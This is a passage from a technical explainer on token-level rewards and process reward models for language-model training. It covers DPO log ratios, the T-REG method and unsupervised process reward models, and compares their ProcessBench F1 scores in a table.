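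Another of their results is more relevant to the token values. The best model for these totals should solve more problems than the reference model, because it shifts probability towards correct solutions. But when the DPO model solved problems itself, its accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 45.2% for the model it started from. So although its log ratios picked out good solutions written by other models, they can't be close to the log ratios that perfect training would produce.

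Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, add token-level information from the language model itself. They ask the reference model to rewrite a response in two ways, once to make it "helpful, correct, coherent, concise" and once to make it "unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent, verbose". For each token of the original response, they compare its probability under the two instructions:

token reward = σ( log( probability under "better" / probability under "worse" ) ) − 0.5

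A token with a probability of 0.3 under the "better" instruction and 0.1 under the "worse" instruction gets a reward of 0.25. During DPO training, an extra term raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers the probability of tokens with negative rewards. Zhou and colleagues keep this term weak by multiplying it by the probability that a rater would choose the rejected response, which they compute from the model's current log ratios. The term therefore fades on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence.

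On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the method improved on DPO by up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 points on Arena-Hard. No rater supplied the token rewards, so the gain comes from what the reference model had already learned about good and bad writing. The extra term also changes the probabilities of whole responses, not just how the same totals are split among tokens.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model without using step labels or final answers. They place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model assigns to each sign. They score several solutions in one text, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train the process reward model to find the markings with the highest joint probability.

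One study had ten process reward models each choose among eight solutions to the same mathematics problems. They included models trained on human step labels, on rollouts and on outcomes through the log ratio. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for a perfect chooser, so models trained to measure quite different things were almost equally useful for choosing solutions.

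### Agreement with human step labels

ProcessBench tests step scores more directly. It contains mathematics solutions written by language models, each labeled with its first wrong step or as having none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a model identifies the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it correctly finds no error in a sound one.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports results for a model trained on rollouts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports results for a model trained on outcomes, which scores a step by the change in its output from the start of the step to the end. The table also includes results from Gao and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues. The models range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so only comparisons within one source are fair.

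| Source | What the step scores come from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO log ratios | 27.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | Log ratios fitted to correct or incorrect outcomes | 25.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | The outcome as a target at every prefix | 39.1 |
| *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* | Rollouts | 27.7 |
| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* | Outcomes, Skywork training data | 23.7 |
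| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* | Outcomes, mathematics training data | 44.9 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | The Qwen model's own sign probabilities | 37.2 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Their trained model, without labels | 48.4 |

The log ratios' low scores fit Gao and colleagues' diagnosis, but they don't prove that the token values are wrong. In the addition example, a program that reports the first step with a negative log ratio would pick "Add them one at a time", and ProcessBench would count this as a failure even if the log ratios were exact.

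A high F1 score doesn't prove that token values are right either. The model of Gadetsky and colleagues estimates whether each step is correct, and its scores need not add up to the total credit of a response. The same method can also get an F1 of 23.7 or 44.9 depending on its training data, so F1 partly measures how well a model knows mathematics.

A model that agrees with annotators can locate errors, which is useful in itself. Human labels still seem to help models do this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that, in its ProcessBench comparison, a model with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall result, while a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low.

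ProcessBench has no labels inside a step. In "55 + 11 = 67", the penalty can fall on "67" or on "11" without changing the step's total score, because the potential can take any value at the prefixes between two step boundaries. A model could therefore mark every step exactly as the annotators do and still place the penalty on any token in an incorrect step.
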